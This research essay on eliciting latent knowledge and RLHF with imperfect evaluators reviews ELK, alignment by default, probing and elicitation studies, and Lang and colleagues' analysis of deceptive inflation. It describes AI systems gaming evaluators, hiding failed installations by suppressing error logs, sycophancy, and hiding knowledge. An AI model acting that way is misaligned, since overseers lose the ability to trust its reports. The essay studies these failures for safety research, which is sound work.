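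*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that wait for the predictor to finish. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, whereas the simulator seems to need the whole video, in case a later clue reveals the theft. But the penalty can favour the simulator if a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and plans to steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has inferred that the camera is rigged, the simulator can already answer that the diamond is safe, because that is what people will believe. The translator has to wait until the predictor has inferred whether the robber will go through with the theft.

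Trainers could also compare answers across similar scenes. A simulator would report tampering that is visible on camera and deny it in an almost identical scene where it isn't visible. But a reporter could also predict the trainers' consistency checks and choose answers that pass them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu admitted that their argument here was far from conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for even the worst case at perhaps 50%.

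In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that one group of entrants suggested testing whether a reporter's internal workings help another model predict human behaviour. A simulator should fail this test because it contains a model of people. ARC's counterexample was a simulator whose human model is so scrambled that nobody can extract it. If simulation takes much less computation than translation, even the scrambled version could take less, so the test might only train the system to hide its model of people.

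Another entry used a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, and so on. Once the robber is fast enough to do this between two frames, the simulator's answer suddenly changes from "stolen" to "safe". The translator's answer stays the same, so trainers could penalise sudden changes. ARC replied that a small change inside the predictor can represent a large change in the world, and an honest reporter's answer should then change suddenly too. For instance, if the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" can reverse one.

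### Keeping the system ignorant of people

If a ready-made human model makes simulation easy, developers could try not to give the system one. Kumar and Garrabrant already argued for this in 2019, mainly because approval is better evidence when the system doesn't model its reviewers.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. If a programming error reversed the goal of a system built around human values, the system might pursue what people most want to avoid. The same error in a system built to solve puzzles would probably do less harm. Outsiders could also try to manipulate a system built around human values by threatening those values. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video, and developing safety methods that need no model of people, such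 as ways to contain a system or limit its side effects.

They conceded that such systems may be hard to use well. An AI that knows nothing about people might be superb at proving theorems, but people would still have to work out how to use the theorems to make the future better. Complete ignorance of people may also be impossible, because even a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever wrote them.

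Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers whether withholding information about people from a system would prevent training from producing a human simulator. Without that information, the system would have no human model to reuse. But Christiano expected some information to leak, since anything people make reveals something about how they think. A system could build a partial human model from these clues and use it to predict answers.

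The training answers are a more basic problem. Each one records what a person concluded from a scene, so a system with enough of them can learn how people reason from what they see. Hiding other facts about people doesn't prevent this, because the trainers have to supply these answers to teach the system to answer questions. Christiano had argued in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that copying this reasoning could be simpler than honest translation, even for a system with no other use for a model of humans.

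He also disliked making safety depend on a secret, because the developers would have to keep the same facts hidden from a system that kept getting better at inferring them. He preferred methods that would work even if the system understood both people and its own training. Still, he accepted that hiding information would break the particular arguments he had given for expecting a simulator, and said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

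Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised further objections in a debate with Garrabrant. An AI needs some information about what people want in order to do it, so Shah treated knowledge of people as a matter of degree. He thought how much an AI needs to know about people usually depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A system that does physics needs to know much less about people than one that does marketing.

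Human oversight adds to that knowledge, particularly if people judge how a system reasons as well as its results. Shah thought this kind of oversight could make AI much safer, but a system trained this way also learns what its overseers consider good reasoning. He guessed, with numbers he admitted were made up, that such oversight might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold but in a marketing system by only 1%.

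Garrabrant agreed that oversight would teach a system about people, but was much less hopeful that oversight would work. He thought inspectors might, with a great deal of work, learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but he had almost no hope that they could tell whether it was modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. The disagreement is largely about how well people will be able to inspect a system's reasoning. Keeping the system ignorant of people gives up a useful safeguard if they can inspect it well, but may be one of the few safeguards left if they can't.

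Developers have in effect already made the choice for chat assistants by training them on human writing. The proposal is more realistic for specialised scientific systems. Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and favoured steering AI towards such work and away from sales and marketing.

### What trained models do with their knowledge

Researchers can now test some of this on real models, and it is fairly clear that a model can have information its answers don't reveal. Marks and Nanda (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge they were trained to suppress. They have learned what their developers want said, which isn't quite human simulation because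 the developers may know that the censored facts are true.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created such cases deliberately. They trained one model to write replies that fit a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. The methods that worked best across their tests involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue, which often led it to reveal the secret. The researchers could check whether they had found the secret because they had put it there, but nobody could make that check in the vault.

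Other researchers look for the truth inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. A probe that worked on questions too hard for humans would be a kind of direct translator. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an encouraging result by Mallen and Belrose, whose probes recovered correct answers from "quirky" language models even when the models' outputs were wrong.

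Probes have done worse on sycophancy, which is closer to what a human simulator does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes carried over between ordinary truth and sycophancy much better in models that hadn't yet been trained as chat assistants, so chat training seems to make the two look less alike inside the network. A probe trained on every kind of example at once did well on all of them, which shows that the information was still there. But training it required labelled examples of sycophantic lies, and in the vault people can't label thefts they can't see.

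A different approach leaves out the evaluator, so the model has no evaluator's mistakes to copy. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. This worked as well as training on the correct answers for a test of common misconceptions and a set of school mathematics problems. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for a set of general instructions.

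What people believe can also form a consistent set of answers, so consistency doesn't guarantee that the method has found the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested methods of this sort on deliberately difficult data, including cases where another feature stands out more than truth. It also tested methods that train on easy questions in the hope of getting honest answers to hard ones, as with ARC's reporter. None was reliable, and combining the methods helped only partly.

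In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model how reliable the evaluator is for each training example, rather than hiding the evaluator. After training, they tell it that the evaluator is reliable. If the model has learned to adapt its answers to the evaluator, it should now give the answers a good evaluator would reward.

In one experiment, small models judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied, and some models were trained with a label showing how easily the evaluator was swayed. Models trained without the label wrongly agreed 47.9% of the time. When models trained with the label were told that the evaluator couldn't be swayed, they wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, even though they had never seen an evaluator that strict in training. Models trained with randomly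 shuffled labels did no better than those without labels, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The method was unreliable even on this simple task, since three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, labelled with their slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model, before this training, was even-handed 82% of the time, so the labels prevented only part of the decline. Both experiments were small, and people could have checked every sum in the first. Neither shows whether describing a perfect evaluator would get a model to report something that no evaluator in its training could have known.

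## The case that understanding people better narrows the gap

A system that can predict people's mistakes can often predict how they would correct those mistakes. It can also predict that they don't want to be fooled. Optimists argue that a good model of people therefore gives a system most of what it needs to serve them well, and that the danger comes from how the system uses the model.

### What people would approve of if they knew more

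In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, reviewers judge an AI's designs for a city's transit network. Suppose the AI has two plans. It can present each with reassuring charts, or it can add a simulation of the morning rush hour. An accurate model of the reviewers might predict these chances of approval:

| | With charts only | With charts and the rush-hour simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 80% | 10% |
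| Plan B | 60% | 70% |

The right-hand column is a rough measure of informed approval, which is the approval people would give if they had the system's information and time to think about it. An AI that shows only the charts and seeks approval will propose Plan A, while one that seeks informed approval will propose Plan B. Both use the same human model, and improving it would make all four numbers more accurate. The remaining problem is motivation, because the AI that proposes Plan A already predicts that the reviewers would object if they saw the simulation but doesn't base its choice on that prediction.

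In the 2010s, Christiano proposed building AI around informed approval. In his "approval-directed" design, an agent called Arthur estimates how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur ignores the ratings an action would cause Hugh to give later. Arthur would therefore gain nothing by locking Hugh into one of Wentworth's thumbs-up suits, because Hugh would hate the idea. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* summarises the hope that such an AI wouldn't lie to its supervisors because they wouldn't want it to, but is sceptical of the training methods that Christiano hoped would produce one.

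Arthur's model of people wouldn't have to be very good to rule out the worst actions. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI that considers taking a user's brain apart to learn from the information in it. Almost any knowledge of people is enough to predict that the user would refuse. A better model would help with less obvious questions, such as whether commuters would walk further to reach a more frequent train.

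Informed approval is harder to define than it looks in the table. Hugh might reach different conclusions depending on who briefs him and in what order, so somebody has to specify what "considering it at length" involves. Nobody can observe informed approval directly, so developers can reward only the ratings people give and hope that training leads the system to aim for something better.

Wentworth and Tyre disagreed about how likely this is in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Wentworth thought an AI would pick up a roughly human concept of happiness by learning to predict the world, without any labelled examples, but he still expected it to aim for high ratings.

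Tyre was more hopeful about motivation. What looks good and what is good usually coincide, so RLHF rewards a mixture of the two, and Tyre expected systems to retain some concern for what is good. Tyre also pointed out that evolution gave people a drive for social status that still works in the modern world. People pursue prestige through careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved. So a crude selection process can attach motivation to an abstract concept, and that motivation can survive a drastic change of surroundings. But evolution presumably favoured the drive because status helped people reproduce. RLHF would likewise favour whichever concept helped a system get high ratings, which may not be the one its developers had in mind.

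### Alignment by default

Three years before that dialogue, Wentworth described how ordinary training might, by luck, produce a model motivated by the right concept. *Alignment By Default* (2020) starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data before anyone gives it feedback.

Predictive power alone wouldn't be enough to locate a person's values. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything the person did, so it would contain their values in some sense, but nobody would know where to find them. Concepts can be easier to find in neural networks, many of which have a single neuron, or a simple pattern across a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about an object matters at a distance. The exact positions of a tree's molecules don't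 affect anything far away, so a network with limited capacity does better to ignore them. He expected a similar summary of human beings to include their values, and put the chance that predictive training produces a simple concept of those values at about 70%.

Feedback, like any data about what people want, is only a stand-in for their values. Wentworth made the unusual suggestion that poor data might help. If the ratings are noisy enough, people's values explain them about as well as a detailed model of the raters does. The system already has a simple concept of values, so it can score well by using that, and it may never learn that modelling the raters would score slightly better.

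As an invented example, suppose ratings depart from people's values in 10 cases out of 100, with five departures following a pattern and five being random slips. A system that uses its concept of values predicts 90 of the ratings, while a system that models the rater predicts 95. Suppose also that specifying the model of the rater takes 100 extra bits. As in Christiano's description-length argument, each extra bit halves a solution's initial probability, so the concept of values starts out far more probable.

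Each rating then provides a little evidence for the model of the rater. The average amount, in bits, is H(0.10) − H(0.05), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measures how much uncertainty is left when predictions fail with probability p. The difference is about 0.18 bits, so the model of the rater catches up after 100/0.18, or roughly 550, ratings. Changing the assumptions changes the number:

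| Patterned errors per 100 | Random slips per 100 | Extra bits to model the rater | Ratings until the rater model catches up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | about 550 |
| 5 | 35 | 100 | about 2,700 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | about 110 |

More random noise keeps the concept of values ahead of a model of the raters for longer, as Wentworth hoped. But a system that already understands raters well needs fewer extra bits to model them, so that model overtakes the concept of values sooner. In this respect, better knowledge of people makes alignment by default less likely.

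Developers can't add unlimited noise, because the ratings must still be good enough to distinguish people's values from other concepts, such as politeness. Wentworth describes this as a window that the data has to hit, and warns that it "may not even exist". If a model has a simple concept of values, he gives a 10–20% chance that training ends up using it. Multiplying by the 70% chance that the model has such a concept gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate is about 10%, or perhaps half that in the long term.

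Wentworth thought the idea was worth describing partly because success would be so valuable. An AI that pursued a basically correct concept of human values could help design its successors without passing on errors that compound over generations. But developers would have no reliable way to tell that they had succeeded. They would probably try various kinds of feedback and keep the AIs that seemed to behave well, which also selects for AIs that only look right. Wentworth thought this was the most likely way for the plan to fail.

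One reader objected that an AI that predicts people extremely well will have a concept of human values, but also concepts of what people say about values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. If the feedback consists of what people say, one of those concepts will almost certainly fit it better than the concept of human values does. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically the reason for his 10–20% estimate. The reader also suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, which might be easier to find inside a network than the concept of their true values, but didn't expect this to work.

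Better human modelling therefore raises one of Wentworth's two estimates and lowers the other. It could raise the 70% to at most 100%, which would increase the overall odds by less than half. If it closed the window, the overall odds would fall to almost nothing. So on Wentworth's account, once a model has a decent concept of human values, more knowledge of raters probably does more harm than good.

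### Random slips and patterned errors

Wentworth's window lasts only while the raters' errors look like noise, and neural networks tolerate noise well. Zack M. Davis used this tolerance as an argument for optimism in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a fictional dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir argues that raters will make mistakes and that training will favour a system that models the rating process. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with experiments on mislabelled data, and asks why biased ratings should lead to death and not just to slightly worse performance.

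In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with random labels. At that extreme, about 11 of every 101 images of a 3 are labelled "3", because some of the random labels are right by chance, and about 10 have each wrong label. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits. With everyday objects in ten categories and ten random labels for every correct one, accuracy was above 85%.

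The networks managed this because random errors don't favour any one wrong answer, so they roughly cancel out and leave a weak signal towards the right one. But learning from such noisy labels takes more data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for every correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also tried biased errors, in which one wrong label was more common than the others. These errors made little difference until the wrong label became about as common as the right one. A commenter on Davis's dialogue took this as evidence against Yudkowsky's point 20, since "people often call this digit a 7" is the kind of simple, predictable error he describes, and it didn't mislead the networks.

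Wentworth replied that the result fits point 20 quite well. The right label was never less common than a wrong one, and when the two were equally common, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%. He expected accuracy to approach zero if the wrong label became more common. He also noted that the test counts only a network's top answer. A network could learn that people label a 1 as a 7 in 20% of cases, give "7" a 20% probability, and still be scored as correct because it gives "1" the highest probability. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network failed to learn the raters' errors. Wentworth didn't think the experiment was very relevant either way.

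A more basic reason to doubt that it applies to human raters is that, in these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on the image itself. Human errors often depend on the details. Suppose raters label 1s correctly except for those with a long top stroke, which they always mistake for 7s. If 5% of 1s have the long stroke, right labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 across all 1s. But every long-stroked 1 is labeled a 7, so a good network will learn to call those 7s too. With language models, the equivalent of the long stroke might be a confident tone or a citation that nobody checks.

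Tolerance of label noise is therefore good evidence that raters' random errors do little harm when there is enough data. It is much weaker evidence about errors that a system can predict from the output, which are the errors a better model of the evaluator would reveal.

### Reasoning with human concepts or about the rater

A system might not use a rater's errors even if they are predictable. In the discussion under the dialogue, Davis cited a distinction Christiano drew in 2015 between two systems that label videos. One predicts the label a human would give. The other labels the video using its own model of how videos relate to descriptions, much like the one in a human brain. The two agree on ordinary videos of apples. But if a video shows only a written message offering the viewer $100 to classify it as an apple, the first system might label it "apple", because the human might take the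 money, while the second would label it a written message.

In Davis's terms, one system reasons about the human, while the other reasons with the human's concepts. A powerful search for whatever the human-predicting system scores highest as an apple would find bribes. Christiano suggested that searching for short programs would tend to produce the system that predicts the human, while searching for small circuits would tend to produce the one that classifies for itself. The system in the vault could likewise either predict a person's belief or report its own.

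Davis, writing partly as Simplicia, thought today's language models mostly reason with human concepts. They get most of their abilities by learning to predict human text, and RLHF then adjusts their behaviour a little. When Davis asked GPT-4 how to get better ratings, bribing the rater was seventh on its list of eight ideas, but GPT-4 doesn't spontaneously bribe its own raters. Simplicia's explanation resembles Turner's view that reward strengthens habits without necessarily becoming the system's goal.

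Simplicia also relied on the usual penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, for drifting away from the starting model. If the starting model behaves in some way with probability p, a policy that always behaves that way has a divergence of at least ln(1/p). If the starting model bribes its rater in one answer out of a million, the minimum divergence for always doing so is about 13.8. If it flatters the user in 30% of its answers, the minimum is only about 1.2. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing bizarre behaviour than at preventing common human vices. Simplicia expected some sycophancy, but considered it far less frightening than threats or bribes.

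Wentworth answered in the character of Doomimir, warning that he wouldn't endorse everything the character said. He argued that models don't bribe or threaten raters because it wouldn't work. At a Boy Scout leadership workshop, he had done an exercise where people tried to get a partner to open a closed fist. He remembered that threats and empty promises failed and that only two people succeeded. One paid his partner a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his into thinking the exercise was over.

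If a model wins approval through trickery, its failures will be hard to see. It might repeat a falsehood that its raters believe, cite sources that nobody has time to check, or recommend something whose harms appear only years later. Pretraining makes such errors easier to predict. It also means that many of them incur only a small drift penalty, since people make the same false claims online.

Davis, again as Simplicia, cited an experiment in which people most preferred summaries from a policy that had drifted only moderately from its starting point. Wentworth objected that the experiment measured success by human ratings, so it couldn't show where those ratings were wrong. Another reader complained that neither side had given numbers. Pretraining may well make raters easier to exploit, but the optimists claim that this doesn't outweigh the good behaviour models also learn.

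Both sides have a point, but part of Simplicia's case has weakened. Simplicia admitted to being "very nervous" about building powerful AI with reinforcement learning alone, and was reassured that language models needed so little of it. But in the test by Højmark and colleagues, o3 became much more responsive to its grader's preferences as reinforcement learning went on. A model can evidently begin with human concepts and later learn to reason about its grader.

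### Deep values and surface preferences

Optimists also assume that when feedback fits several explanations, a model will tend to choose the one people care about. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this when they learn about a user from past choices.

Suppose a user repeatedly chooses between two AI assistants. The first always avoids harm and writes formally, while the second always puts justice first and writes informally. The user picks the first every time, which either its value or its writing style could explain. The test then swaps the two writing styles. A model that bases its predictions on the user's values will predict that the user picks the harm-avoiding assistant again, while a model that bases them on the user's taste in writing will predict a switch to the other assistant, which now writes formally.

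Ashkinaze and colleagues built 400 such combinations from 11 values and 20 surface preferences. The values included honesty-like duties and social values such as tradition, while the surface preferences were ones people had judged to be shallow. The scenarios came from fields such as law, finance and healthcare. Each model answered 12,000 questions, and in each one it saw 5, 20 or 40 past choices and then predicted a new one.

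Across nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the average share of predictions that followed the value was 30%. Guessing would give 50%, and every model scored below that. More examples didn't help. Larger models did slightly worse overall, although the differences were small and went both ways:

| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 37% | 24% |
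| GPT-4o (mini and full) | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 (mini and full) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Lite and full) | 34% | 40% |

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. Telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%. The models did understand the values, since they matched options to values accurately when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options expressed. But they had trouble inferring from the choices that a value was responsible. This is a problem for *Alignment By Default*, because Wentworth's plan needs feedback to pick out a concept that the model already has.

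The benchmark is a weaker test of that plan than it may seem. The models learned from examples in a prompt, whereas Wentworth had further training in mind. They also predicted a user's choice rather than choosing their own aims. Predicting that someone will stick with formal writing is sometimes reasonable, because values don't govern every choice. The newest models tested date from April 2025, so current ones may do better, though the results give no reason to expect size alone to help.

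The benchmark is also deliberately harsh, because the value and the surface feature coincide in every example the model sees. Real feedback usually contains exceptions, and a few can be enough to teach a model the difference. Simplicia mentions a video-game agent that learned to run to the right because its target, a coin, was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes taught the agent to go for the coin. Doomimir replies that with a powerful system, developers would have to anticipate such a confusion before it did any damage. To separate approval from correctness this way, developers would need examples in which the evaluator is wrong and somebody knows it.

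## Using a model of the evaluator's beliefs to correct the feedback

A developer can correct for an evaluator's mistakes by modeling what the evaluator believed. In the robot-hand experiment, people approved because they thought the hand had grasped the object. A developer who knew this could treat the approval as evidence that people wanted the hand to grasp the object, not that they wanted it positioned in front of the camera.

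On this view, how dangerous a model of the evaluator is depends on whether it is used to win approval or to interpret it. Lang and colleagues analyzed both uses mathematically.

### What RLHF maximises when the evaluator has a partial view

Suppose an AI agent carries out a task, producing a sequence of events s. The true return, G(s), is the value the evaluator would put on those events if they knew everything that had happened. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a video or a log file. Their belief, B(s | o), is the probability they give to s after seeing o.

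The evaluator judges the observation by averaging the true return over everything that might have happened, weighted by their belief. This average is the apparent return:

G-obs(s) = the sum, over every possible sequence s′, of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here o is what the evaluator sees when s happens. If the evaluator thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a success worth 10 or a failure worth −4, the apparent return is 3 whichever one occurred.

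When comparing two observations, the evaluator is more likely to prefer the one with the higher apparent return, with a probability given by the same formula that reward models use. An ordinary reward model doesn't account for what the evaluator couldn't see, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G-obs instead of the G that the developers wanted, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The policy then maximises J-obs, the average of G-obs over the sequences it produces, rather than J, the average of G.

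This result requires that the same events always produce the same observation. It also assumes that the evaluator's choices follow their beliefs in this orderly way. Lang and colleagues consider that optimistic. They expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice, because real people have further biases. The same problems affect direct preference optimisation.

### Two ways to look better

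An evaluator can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which G-obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G-obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a policy that is truly best:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and also a higher J-obs. It looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
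- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but also a lower J. It corrects the evaluator's doubts and does worse work as a result.

Their central theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, that the policy RLHF prefers isn't truly best, and that the truly best policy isn't one that RLHF prefers. Under these conditions, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

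The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J-obs − J. Moving from the best policy to the one RLHF prefers raises J-obs and lowers J, so this difference grows. It can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's co-authors, gave Filan childhood examples of both in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A boy who wants to go out and play can sweep the dirt under the couch so that his parents think the house is clean, which is deceptive inflation. He can also carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, which is overjustification because the detour wastes time and blocks the television.

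Neither definition requires the system to understand its evaluator. Emmons told Filan that the definitions leave out the agent's internal reasoning on purpose, because an agent can learn by trial and error to do things that mislead people. So this kind of deception requires only approval-seeking in the broad sense. Filan also saw a benefit in overjustification, since developers who are worried about an AI may want it to spend some effort keeping them informed.

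### Silence in an installation log

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so that the log still shows successes but not failures. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one loses the agent an extra r points.

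If the log shows that the drivers were installed but doesn't include CUDA, the agent either never tried to install CUDA or failed and hid the error. The evaluator's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure. The table shows average returns for r = 1, with the best option in each group in bold.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does after the drivers | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
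| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries openly | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 50% | Tries and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | **1** | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| 10% | Tries and hides errors | −3.4 | **−0.7** | −2.9 |

When CUDA has a 50% chance of installing, the agent should try to install it without hiding errors. But if the evaluator sees no error and suspects a hidden failure with 50% probability, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. A visible failure loses the agent 5 points. Silence loses it the evaluator's suspicion multiplied by (5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure. With r at 1, that is 3 points. Hiding therefore scores better than showing a failure as long as suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), or about 83%. If the evaluator minded hidden failures more and r were 5, this threshold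 would fall to 50%.

When the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of succeeding, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A trusting evaluator still teaches it to try CUDA and hide any errors. A suspicious evaluator teaches it to try CUDA with errors visible, even though it will probably fail, to prove that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification. No level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy, because trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. If the installation fails, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it succeeds, the log is better.

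In another example, the agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation produces no output. A verbose setting also reports success, but in a long printout that the evaluator would prefer not to see. In the paper's figures, relative to stopping after Python, a success is worth 5 with the default setting and 4 with the verbose one (if the printout subtracts 1 point), and a failure is worth −1. With a 50% chance of success, trying to install NumPy is worth 2 on average with the default setting and 1.5 with the verbose one, while skipping it is worth 0.

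Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that silence means success. Skipping NumPy then appears to be worth 4.5, more than either way of trying, so RLHF teaches the agent to do nothing and get credit for a success. If the evaluator puts the chance at 10%, skipping appears to be worth only 0.5, and the agent learns to use the verbose setting. The learned behavior changes at 30%. RLHF never teaches the agent to make the quiet attempt, which is the best option, because that attempt leaves at best the same log as skipping and at worst an error.

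Telling evaluators to be more suspicious therefore doesn't always help, because it stops the agent from hiding errors in some cases but causes pointless demonstrations in others. Lang and colleagues also construct a case where ordinary RLHF fails whichever outcome the evaluator favours. Two outcomes look identical, but one is much better. The action that leads to the better one sometimes produces a third outcome, which looks different. If the evaluator favours the appearance that the first two share, RLHF trains the agent to produce the worse of them, because the action that leads to it produces that appearance every time. If the evaluator favours the third outcome, RLHF trains the agent to produce that instead.

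In the CUDA example, the behaviour of simulated agents trained on the installation tasks switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, there were four exceptions, in which the agent used the verbose setting although the theory predicted that it would skip the installation.

J-obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly which policy produced the log, knows how the environment works and reasons perfectly. An evaluator who knows that an agent hides its errors reads silence as failure every time, so in the top half of the table the apparent return of hiding falls to its true value of 3. If they know that an agent always stops after the drivers, they don't treat silence as a bad sign, and stopping gets its true value of 1. The evaluator may still misjudge single runs, but the errors cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. The evaluator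 would have to know the full policy and revise their reading of every log as training changed the policy.

### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers may find it easier to learn what evaluators believe than to make them ideal. Judging by their choices, the evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a successful NumPy installation rates the silent log 4.5 points above stopping after Python. Developers can work out the value of stopping from other logs, such as those that report errors, because these involve the same steps and the evaluator has no doubt about what happened. If V is the value of a quiet success, then 0.9 × V = 4.5, so V is 5. For the distrustful evaluator, 0.1 × V = 0.5, so V is again 5. Once developers account for each evaluator's beliefs, they recover the correct value from either one's feedback, and the agent learns to install NumPy quietly.

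The correction can fail even when developers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely, their choices depend only on the average of the two cases' values. Raising one value by 20 points and lowering the other by 20 would leave every choice unchanged. A reward model might therefore assign a very high value to success with error messages suppressed, and the agent would suppress them.

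Lang and colleagues describe exactly what the feedback leaves undetermined, which they call the ambiguity. Even unlimited feedback from an evaluator with known beliefs determines the true return only up to a constant and certain other changes. These changes must average to zero for every observation, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs, and each must be a possible sum of rewards for individual states. The correction works in the NumPy example because of the second condition, since the other logs fix the value of every step except the quiet success.

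Lang and colleagues compared ordinary and belief-corrected RLHF in four versions of the installation tasks, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had specified. The corrected method found the best policy in three versions, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the fourth version, the corrected method's agent still hid errors because of the ambiguity in the CUDA example. One of the three versions where the method succeeded also had this ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The experiments show that the correction can work when developers know the evaluator's beliefs perfectly, but they don't show how to learn a real person's beliefs.

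Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs can lead to worse choices than ordinary RLHF. Suppose an agent has three actions, worth 1, 1 and 2 points, and the evaluator can't tell the first two apart. Ordinary RLHF gives the first two a value of 1 and correctly picks the third. If the evaluator considers the first two equally likely, a method that corrects for this belief can determine only that their values average 1. Values of 5 and −3 would also fit the feedback, and an agent trained on those would pick the first action. Developers need either another rule for choosing among the values that fit the feedback or a policy that acts cautiously when the right values are uncertain.

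Developers will also get the evaluator's beliefs slightly wrong. In the NumPy example, suppose they underestimate the evaluator's trust in silence by two percentage points. If the real figure is 90% and they assume 88%, they infer a value of 5.1 for a quiet success, close to the true value of 5. If the real figure is 10% and they assume 8%, they infer 6.25, which is 25% too high. An evaluator who hardly considers a possibility gives little information about its value, so the same error in the belief model has a larger effect.

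A general theorem in the paper shows that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the error in those beliefs. The multiplier grows as the situation gets closer to ambiguous. The bound applies to every policy, so an agent can't exceed it by searching harder for a mistake to exploit. But the theorem doesn't apply where ambiguity remains, as in the CUDA example.

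### Modelling what the evaluator notices

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people reading a long log think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw, rather than assigning a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced the log. Each feature has a value to the evaluator. The true return is the sum of these values weighted by how strongly each feature is present, while the feedback is the same sum weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present.

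In the paper's coding example, the evaluator rates several pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator never notices a flaw in any of the code, the ratings contain no information about how much flaws matter. A reward function that favours flaws fits the ratings just as well as one that penalises them.

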